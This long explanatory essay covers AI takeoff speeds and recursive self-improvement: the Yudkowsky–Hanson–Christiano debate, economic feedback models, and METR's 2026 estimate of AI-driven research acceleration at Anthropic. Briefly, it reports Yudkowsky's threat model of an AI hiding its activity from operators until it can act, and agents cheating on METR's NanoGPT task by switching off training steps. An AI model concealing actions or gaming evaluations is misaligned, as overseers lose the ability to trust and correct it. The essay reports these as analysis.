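*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. Suppose an AI becomes twice as intelligent, and this doubles the effort going into its improvement. If recalcitrance stays the same, progress becomes twice as fast. If recalcitrance also doubles, the pace doesn't change, and if it quadruples, progress slows to half its old rate.

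The ratio helps show where people disagree. Good's unstated assumption is about recalcitrance, and so is much of the argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson, because a field that needs a few big insights may suddenly become easy, while one that needs thousands of small ones probably won't. But nobody can use the ratio to settle these disagreements without measuring both quantities. METR researchers still consider the effect of more capable AI systems on the pace of algorithmic progress to be the most uncertain relationship in their model of the feedback.

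### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for a slow takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already be extremely useful, so the world would start to change before superintelligence arrived. By the same reasoning, he expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it.

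Competition strengthens this argument. If it is worth spending a certain sum on an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth spending half as much six months earlier on one that could merely transform the world. Whoever funded the weaker AI would make enormous profits for six months before the stronger one arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes how the feedback could also build up gradually. A coding assistant might do 1% of the work of making a new AI, later systems might do 5% or 50%, and an AGI could do all of it.

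Yudkowsky replied to the essay point by point (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). His main objection is that an AI with 95% of a later one's technology may have less than 10% of its impact. For example, a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but none was a working aeroplane that flew 80% slower. An AI's strategy can also create a jump in impact, because the AI would have a reason to wait while it could hide only 95% of what it was doing from its operators, and a reason to act once it could hide everything.

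He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where a tiny change can make a huge difference to the outcome. If each round of fission causes 0.999 times as many fissions as the last, the reaction dies out. If the figure is 1.001, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. But just above the threshold of 1, the speed depends on how long each round takes. At 1.001, a reaction needs almost 700 rounds to double. Neutrons get through that many quickly, but AI developers who took three months over each round would need more than 170 years. A sudden takeoff would require feedback well above the threshold or very short rounds.

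Yudkowsky's examples show that jumps happen, but he picked them because they were jumps. Christiano's argument fits best where many competitors spend heavily and can sell each version of a product, as AI companies now do. It fits less well if a company keeps its best system for internal research, because outsiders may then see little of the intermediate stages.

### How fast is a slow takeoff?

Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be very fast by ordinary standards. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% growth a year, more than China achieved even in the best years of its boom after 1978.

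People also mean different things by "slow". According to the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow is therefore moderate on Bostrom's scale.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. The figures below hold human output at 100:

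| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Between year 0 and year 4, total output almost doubles, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. The takeoff would then count as slow by Christiano's test, even though growth would look ordinary in year 1 and reach 50% a year by year 4.

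Christiano argues that a slow takeoff is more likely, but he thinks there is about a one in three chance of a fast one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

The three main positions compare like this:

| | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Probably very fast, though two years would still fit | Much faster growth than today's | A few years of rapid growth before output doubles in one year |
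| **Continuity** | A jump once AI can improve itself well enough | Many small innovations, with rare rises in the growth rate of the whole economy | Mostly continuous |
| **Concentration** | One AI could overtake the world | Gains spread across many firms | Rivals with slightly weaker systems limit a leader's advantage |

### Do humans and chimpanzees set a precedent?

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a jump is that humans went to the Moon and chimpanzees didn't. The two species have similar brains and, by his figure, share 95% of their DNA. In 2008 he said this only "lightly suggests" a threshold, because their lineages had separated long enough ago for many complex changes to accumulate. He relied on the comparison more heavily in 2021.

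Christiano objects that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, so a general ability to invent things could stay undeveloped for a long time and then appear quickly. He expects AI developers to find weaker versions first, because they are always looking for useful abilities. Yudkowsky replies that what evolution selected for doesn't matter. A fairly small number of genetic changes led to a mind that could handle farming and nuclear physics, so he concludes that designs that make such leaps must exist.

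Both points can be true. Human evolution is good evidence that small changes can have very broad effects, but much weaker evidence about whether AI companies would miss every useful intermediate stage.

Hanson attributes the difference between the species to culture. Knowledge had previously died with each individual, but once humans became good enough at passing it on, it accumulated. He then asks what else is continually being lost that might accumulate. One possible answer for AI is experience. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' test, so what it learned with one user was mostly unavailable when it worked with the next. If developers fix this, millions of copies could pool what they learn, and progress might jump for the same kind of reason it did with human culture.

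The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is less helpful for predicting whether one AI project would pull ahead of the others. Chimpanzees couldn't copy human inventions well enough to catch up, but AI companies can study one another's products and hire one another's staff.

### What do chess and Go show?

Yudkowsky used chess to argue that an AI that understood its own design could benefit far more from new hardware than a brute-force program would. Chess players seem to gain rank roughly in proportion to the time they spend studying, whereas a simple search program needs exponentially more computation for the same gains. He thought this was because Garry Kasparov, the world champion, understood patterns in the game, while IBM's Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of moves.

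But Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, after chess programs had improved gradually for decades. Chess is evidence that understanding makes search more efficient, but not that machines need understanding to overtake people.

Go is a better example for those who expect jumps. DeepMind's AlphaGo broke the previous trend in computer Go, even though most of its technology already existed. People who expect gradual change reply that Go programs had already reached strong amateur level by 2012, and that DeepMind used far more computing power than earlier projects. Both accounts fit the record, because a large increase in investment can produce a jump without any secret insight. AlphaGo also shows that one well-funded team can pull ahead for a while. It shows little about self-reinforcing research, since a program that plays Go cannot design its own successor.

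### Does past economic growth favour gradual change?

Hanson compares a possible takeoff with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, which he identifies as the three events that greatly and lastingly raised growth rates in the past few million years. He thinks that better ways of spreading innovations caused all three, and that the gains have become less concentrated each time. Humans displaced their rivals almost completely. When farming spread through Europe, only about 20% to 50% of the later population descended from the invading farmers, and the rest from locals who adopted their methods. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but didn't gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe.

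Yudkowsky objects that every economic model based on this history assumes unmodified human minds. He asks whether the past fifty years would have gone the same way if researchers themselves had run on the latest computer chips. Hanson replies that economies already contain many factors that speed each other up, and that these usually produce steady exponential growth because other factors hold them back.

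Hanson calls his comparison useful but weak, which seems right for three events. It is most informative about concentration, since he has a plausible reason for the pattern. Inventors can keep less to themselves when their innovations are easier to copy. The comparison is less informative about speed, because three earlier increases in the growth rate give little reason to rule out a fourth.

### Which side do language models fit?

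In 2008, neither debater expected language models. Hanson thought that scanning human brains and running them on computers would probably work first, while Yudkowsky expected programmers to design AI directly. Hanson's emphasis on content and computing power has held up well, since language models learn from enormous amounts of text and improve with more computation. But he also admired Cyc, a project that entered facts into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky was right that a system able to learn would matter more than a long list of facts.

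A reader who commented under *Hard Takeoff* came closer than either of them. He suggested that the code of a true AI would probably be small and already well optimised, while its mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients. The AI might then gain little from rewriting its code and find its mind too complicated to understand. Another reader pointed out that building a better successor would work just as well as self-improvement. So far, the feedback mostly works this way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives examples in which AI helps write the code for new systems and runs experiments to improve them. Each new model still has to be trained, which takes much longer than the five minutes Yudkowsky imagined for expanding onto new hardware.

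AI progress overall looks fairly gradual. Capability on the Epoch index has risen for years, and companies have sold each generation of models while working on the next. But a combined index can rise smoothly while particular abilities jump, as the mathematical ability of Anthropic's models did on FrontierMath in 2026. Yudkowsky made a similar point about GPT-3, whose abilities seemed to improve over GPT-2's in many areas at once. A jump in the ability to do AI research would matter far more for takeoff than a smooth rise in the average.

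Economic output has so far fit Yudkowsky's expectations better. AI can prove famous mathematical conjectures, yet world output is growing nowhere near 19% a year, the rate at which it would double in four years. Yudkowsky had predicted that regulation and slow adoption would keep even impressive AI from showing up much in output figures, and that growth would look normal until a superintelligent system suddenly ended it. The four-year doubling Christiano expects could still come first, so we can't tell from present figures which of them is right.

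The evidence on concentration favours Hanson for now, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier. Stronger feedback could change this. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. A three-month lead now amounts to three months of progress, but if research went ten times faster at both companies, the same lead would amount to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The rival could narrow the gap by copying the leader's methods if the leader released enough about them.

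## When would AI that improves AI keep accelerating?

Bostrom's ratio compares the effort that goes into improving AI with the difficulty of improving it further. Economists have a more specific version that uses quantities researchers can roughly estimate from past data. The simplest form assumes that AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed. Progress then keeps accelerating if doubling the total research effort to date more than doubles the efficiency of AI. Published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold.

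### Elasticity

Economists build these models from *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, when the other inputs stay the same. If a bakery hires 1% more bakers and bakes 0.6% more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is 0.6. The effect compounds over larger changes, so twice as many bakers would bake $2^{0.6}$, or about 1.5, times as much bread.

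Elasticities multiply along a chain. If 1% more bakers make 0.6% more bread, and 1% more bread brings in 0.5% more revenue, then 1% more bakers bring in 0.3% more revenue. When a chain leads back to its starting point, the product is the strength of the feedback. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) draw AI research as a diagram of arrows, each with an elasticity. They multiply the elasticities along each loop and add up the products. If the total is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

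### Jones's equation

Most of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the 20th century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Applied to AI, it is

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

- $A$ is *algorithmic efficiency*. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the computing power, $A$ has doubled.
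- $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which $A$ is rising.
- $L$ is the amount of research labour.
- $\delta$ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- $\lambda$ is the elasticity of progress with respect to labour. It is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
- $\beta$ is how quickly ideas get harder to find. AI researchers can only discover once, for example, that removing duplicated text from the training data helps.

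Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of efficiency, $\delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$. With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as $A$ rises. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 24%, and a company would need 59% more researchers to restore it. Companies have sustained AI progress partly by hiring at roughly that rate or faster.

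### What changes when AI does the research

Now suppose AI can do all the work of AI research. The amount of labour then depends on how much computing power $C$ the company has for running AI researchers, and on how efficiently they use it:

$$L = C \cdot A$$

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

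With computing power fixed, only the last term changes. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the pace of progress by $2^{\lambda}$. But ideas have become harder to find, which divides the pace by $2^{\beta}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before, so growth accelerates only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$.

If the first doubling takes 6 months, the later ones take this long, in months:

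| | $\lambda=0.6$, $\beta=0.4$ | $\lambda=\beta$ | $\lambda=0.4$, $\beta=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 5.2 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 | 6 | 10.4 |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 | 6 | 20.9 |
| **All ten doublings** | **about 35** | **60** | **about 121** |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. Even in the slowest case this takes only ten years, so a feedback loop can produce a great deal of progress while being too weak to keep accelerating. In the fastest case, the time each doubling takes shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 46 months. On a graph, efficiency would climb towards a vertical line at that point, called a *vertical asymptote*.

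The ratio $\lambda/\beta$, the *return to research*, also helps determine whether progress accelerates when AI does only part of the work. Suppose the return is 1.5, but making AI 1% more efficient raises total research effort by only 0.4%, because people still do much of it. The strength of the loop is then 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, below the threshold of 1 for acceleration. If research effort rose by 0.7% instead, the strength would be 1.05, and progress would accelerate before AI had taken over all the work. With a return below 1, even full automation would not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues criticise earlier writers for treating full automation as sufficient. Their rough calibration puts today's loop below the threshold.

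### How Eth and Davidson estimate the return to research

We can find the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ without measuring each separately. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the extra labour must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This ratio, the return to research, then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. We have decades of data on both rates from human research.

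Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used such data in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for self-sustaining acceleration from better software alone.

They illustrate this with an imaginary AGI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same hardware can run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AGIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AGIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, an infinite number of doublings would be complete eight months from the start. The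 dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

For real fields, they rely mostly on estimates by Epoch AI:

| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
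| Solvers for logic puzzles with true-or-false variables | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. The median algorithm improved by about 28% a year on large problems, while employment and degrees in computing grew by around 7% a year. Eth and Davidson give more weight to image recognition, which is closer to today's AI. They then adjust upwards to a range of about 1 to 4, because these figures leave out new capabilities and much of the gain from techniques applied after a model's main training. They lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world where computing power stays fixed, because past researchers had more and more computing power for experiments.

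They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is "at least decently likely". That is a fair reading of a range that includes 1, but the range depends heavily on judgment. The table does not cover language modelling, and its image-recognition figure measures how efficiently a system can be trained, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently a trained system can be used.

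A return above 1 is not unusual and doesn't cause an explosion by itself. Davidson earlier estimated that the cost of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, though he thought this might be too high. Chips improved quickly for decades, but this didn't cause an explosion because people were still doing the research.

### How large and how quick would the gain be?

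In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They give equal weight to research labour and the computing power used for experiments. Extra labour then counts for less, so $\lambda$ has to be more than twice $\beta$ for progress to accelerate.

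They estimate the return to research in several steps:

1. They start from 1.4, the estimate for image recognition.
2. More efficient training also produces more capable models, so they double it to 2.8.
3. Improvements made after the main training raise it to about 4.
4. Fixed computing power for experiments lowers it to about 3.
5. Researchers would no longer get the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware, which lowers it to about 1.7.
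6. By 2030 the remaining ideas will probably be harder to find, which leaves about 1.2.

Their range around this central estimate is 0.4 to 3.6. The estimate depends heavily on the doubling in the second step. Without it, the same chain of steps ends at about 0.6, and progress slows down.

The model also limits how efficient software can become. The limit is a guess, somewhere between a million and ten million billion times current efficiency, and the return falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. With the central estimates, progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

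"How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?" gives about a 60% chance that AI improving AI would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The paper attributes half of recent progress to better software and half to more computing power, so achieving three years of overall progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software progress at the recent rate.

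These forecasts depend less on self-sustaining acceleration than they seem to. Davidson and Houlden assume that software progress becomes between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8, as soon as AI replaces the human researchers. If the pace then stayed constant, there would be about a 60% chance of three years of progress in one year and a 17% chance of ten years of progress in one year. The full model gives 57% and 18%. Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. A constant pace would give about a 21% chance of three years of progress in four months, compared with 41% in the full model.

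So the size of the initial jump deserves at least as much scrutiny as the return to research. The evidence for it is thin. Five researchers whom Davidson and Houlden cite gave estimates ranging from a 2-fold to a 20-fold speed-up in overall AI progress. When the same people estimated each source of speed-up separately, their average estimate almost tripled. The jump would also be smaller if AI that falls short of full automation has already made the easiest discoveries, which it may have.

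### Feedback through chips and the economy

Holding computing power fixed simplifies the mathematics, but AI could also design better chips and earn money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an *innovation network*, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and adds an economic loop, in which higher output finances more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

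Two fields that speed each other up can keep accelerating even if neither could do so alone. Suppose 1% better software speeds up software progress by 0.9% and chip progress by 0.2%, while 1% better chips speed up chip progress by 0.9% and software progress by 0.2%. Neither field can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.9 is below the threshold of 1. But when both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is above the threshold. With more fields and unequal elasticities, growth accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of elasticities, which measures the combined strength of the feedback, is above 1.

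In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors leads to a vertical asymptote within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so the six years are not a forecast from today. It is more useful for showing that a modest contribution from other sectors can make up for a software loop slightly too weak to keep accelerating on its own.

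Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop would be enough by itself to keep progress accelerating: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops most likely to be enough are probably also the slowest, since a company can change its code in an afternoon but needs years to build a chip factory. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to take longer.

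### Can a million more researchers always help?

All these models assume that $\lambda$ stays the same however many researchers there are. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, going from one billion AI researchers to two billion speeds up progress by the same factor as going from ten to twenty. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify, build and test improvements, and some of these steps have to wait for others.

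Trammell therefore adds another quantity, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI itself, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it only keeps up with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it indefinitely.

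Nobody has good estimates of how fast this technology improves. Human organisations are a poor guide, because AI agents can start with identical knowledge and share their work instantly. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-off gain. He suggests giving bigger and bigger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when extra agents stop helping. The objection weakens any forecast that relies on the equation long after the number of researchers has multiplied, but it doesn't weaken the case for a fast start.

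### Faster than exponential, but with no vertical asymptote

Forecasts based on curves with a vertical asymptote, which reach infinity at a finite date, have a poor record. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives the example of Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who in 1960 fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population. They calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth had been slowing for decades when that date passed last month.

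Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become literally infinite. His objection in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is that the standard equation leaves no middle ground. If the exponent on $A$ is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. If it is even slightly above 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote. Other equations allow something in between, such as

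$$\dot{A} = A \log A$$

Here the growth rate is $\log A$, which keeps rising as $A$ rises, so growth is faster than any exponential. But the rate rises slowly enough that $A$ is finite at every future date.

With smooth equations like these, the middle ground is narrow. It becomes much wider once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the *generation time*. In one round, AI might design a new model, train it and put it to work. If every round takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 in a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so efficiency can't become infinite by any date, however large the improvements are.

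In the worked example, with $\lambda$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.4, the smooth equation has its asymptote at about 46 months. If improvements instead took effect only once a month, with the same growth rate at each level of efficiency, AI would be roughly 26,000 times as efficient by then. Growth would still be speeding up, but there would be no asymptote.

A vertical asymptote requires the cycle time to shrink towards zero fast enough that all the cycles together take a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI does the work of doubling chip speeds, and each doubling makes the AI twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If later cycles instead took a half, a third, a quarter of the first cycle's time and so on, they would still shrink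 towards zero, but their total length would grow without limit, so there would be no asymptote.

Ord thinks cycle times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better training process takes months. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, and the gains would probably run out quickly. Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about training times because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. They think retraining would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. Both views can be right if training runs get much shorter before they reach a minimum length.

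Ord expects a period of accelerating growth as machines replace people and the cycles get shorter. If the cycles then stop shrinking and each one improves AI by the same percentage, growth settles into a much faster exponential. Eventually it levels off as AI approaches some limit. In that case, a company that measured its feedback during the accelerating period could easily mistake that period for the start of endless acceleration.

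Looking at growth rates alone wouldn't correct the mistake. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, growth would be faster than exponential but would have no vertical asymptote. A measured total elasticity above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but the measurement applies only to the range it covers. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their cycle times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This would help because a floor on cycle time could show up before growth slowed.

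The correction matters less for safety than for the mathematics. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace never rose again, the world would still get a decade's worth of progress, at the old pace, every year.

### Efficiency is not intelligence

Most of these equations describe gains in efficiency rather than intelligence. When $A$ doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, but each one is no smarter than before. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Davidson and Houlden include gains in capability, but only by converting them into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful.

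That conversion is questionable if a less capable system cannot do some research at all. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible and models two kinds of progress separately. *Efficiency* is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. *Capability* is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

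AI that improves AI would keep accelerating only if its efficiency and capability both improved fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency by dividing its growth rate of 0.92 by the 0.86 growth rate of research staff, both in logarithmic units per year. This gives 1.07, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still requires people, and attributes a little under half of the horizon's growth to better software. The resulting return is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

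Both returns are above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Efficiency is the weaker link in 80% of the simulations. That finding doesn't depend on exactly where the threshold lies, but it does depend on METR's tasks being a good sample of AI research. Real research is messier than those tasks, so AI may be taking it over more slowly than the capability estimate implies.

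The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth. Existing estimates of that growth rate differ by a factor of about ten.

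## How strongly is AI speeding up AI research now?

In October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and AI assistance seems to explain most of the increase. The estimate comes from METR, which had unusually deep access to the company's internal data. The best available calibration suggests that the feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, is still too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself but is getting stronger.

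AI progress also sped up in 2024, when AI could do much less research than it can now. Epoch AI compared four measures of progress with a single straight trend from 2023 onward and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate trends for reasoning and other models fitted these three measures best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Other curves fitted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate.

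### METR's study of Anthropic

On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of algorithmic efficiency, computing power, headcount and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

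METR measured capability with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks progress on well-specified tasks is now roughly twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Mowshowitz reports that including the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old rate.

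The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that the computing power used to train models did not start growing faster. It attributes most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mainly helps people do research and has so far made few fully autonomous contributions. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more data.

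Some researchers at rival companies were unconvinced, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee. One objection is that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its capabilities. This objection is compatible with METR's finding about training, because a company can also buy computing power for experiments and for running AI agents. If Anthropic did so, part of the acceleration came from higher spending, and progress would slow if that spending stopped growing.

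The report, which uncutnews.ch published in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists reasons why METR's estimate might be too low or too high. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. It could be too high because the AECI favours tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look impressive.

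Readers can't assess most of this for themselves. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions as a way to protect commercial secrets and keep a "roadmap" from others who want to go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The public version includes the rise in AECI scores, but readers have to trust METR much more for the claim that AI caused most of that rise.

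One reason for that trust is that METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to models and free usage, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Another is that its team had not expected a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

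Anthropic's public estimates have risen too. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI made research significantly faster but did not yet put the speed-up at twofold, according to Benzinga (2026). METR, which also read a private version, says the public one understated the acceleration. A few days before METR published its study, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

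### Anthropic's figures on its own work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all put the gain in a researcher's total output above twofold. In one common kind of model, if the elasticity of research output with respect to code is one third, eight times as much code doubles output, because $8^{1/3} = 2$. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him. His assumption about the code is doubtful, since code gets longer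 when nobody has to type it. In late 2025, many Anthropic employees also thought Claude's code was worse than human code, and by mid-2026 they thought it was only about as good.

Claude is strongest at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This is one of the tasks that AI now does much better than people, but most research can't be scored by timing code and checking that its output is correct.

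Anthropic also tried to measure judgment. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's answer in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, if the judge doesn't favour newer versions of itself.

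In another project, Claude agents designed their own experiments on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing power. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in a week. People still chose the problem and the scoring method, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

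METR found a less favourable result with NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train faster. It estimated how much money could be spent on AI agents before human work became the better investment. The Decoder reports that for the best agents the figure was in the low thousands of dollars, compared with about $250,000 worth of human effort so far. The agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end. METR tested no model newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the figure for current models is probably higher.

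By the autumn, Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, according to a list by one of the company's critics that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Claude's share of the progress could be much smaller if people keep the most important tasks.

### How well can staff judge their own productivity?

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees in its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, and the median answer was four times as much. By the time of METR's study, users of the best internal model put the figure at around 12 times on average, about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR took the 12-times estimate from interviews and informal Slack polls.

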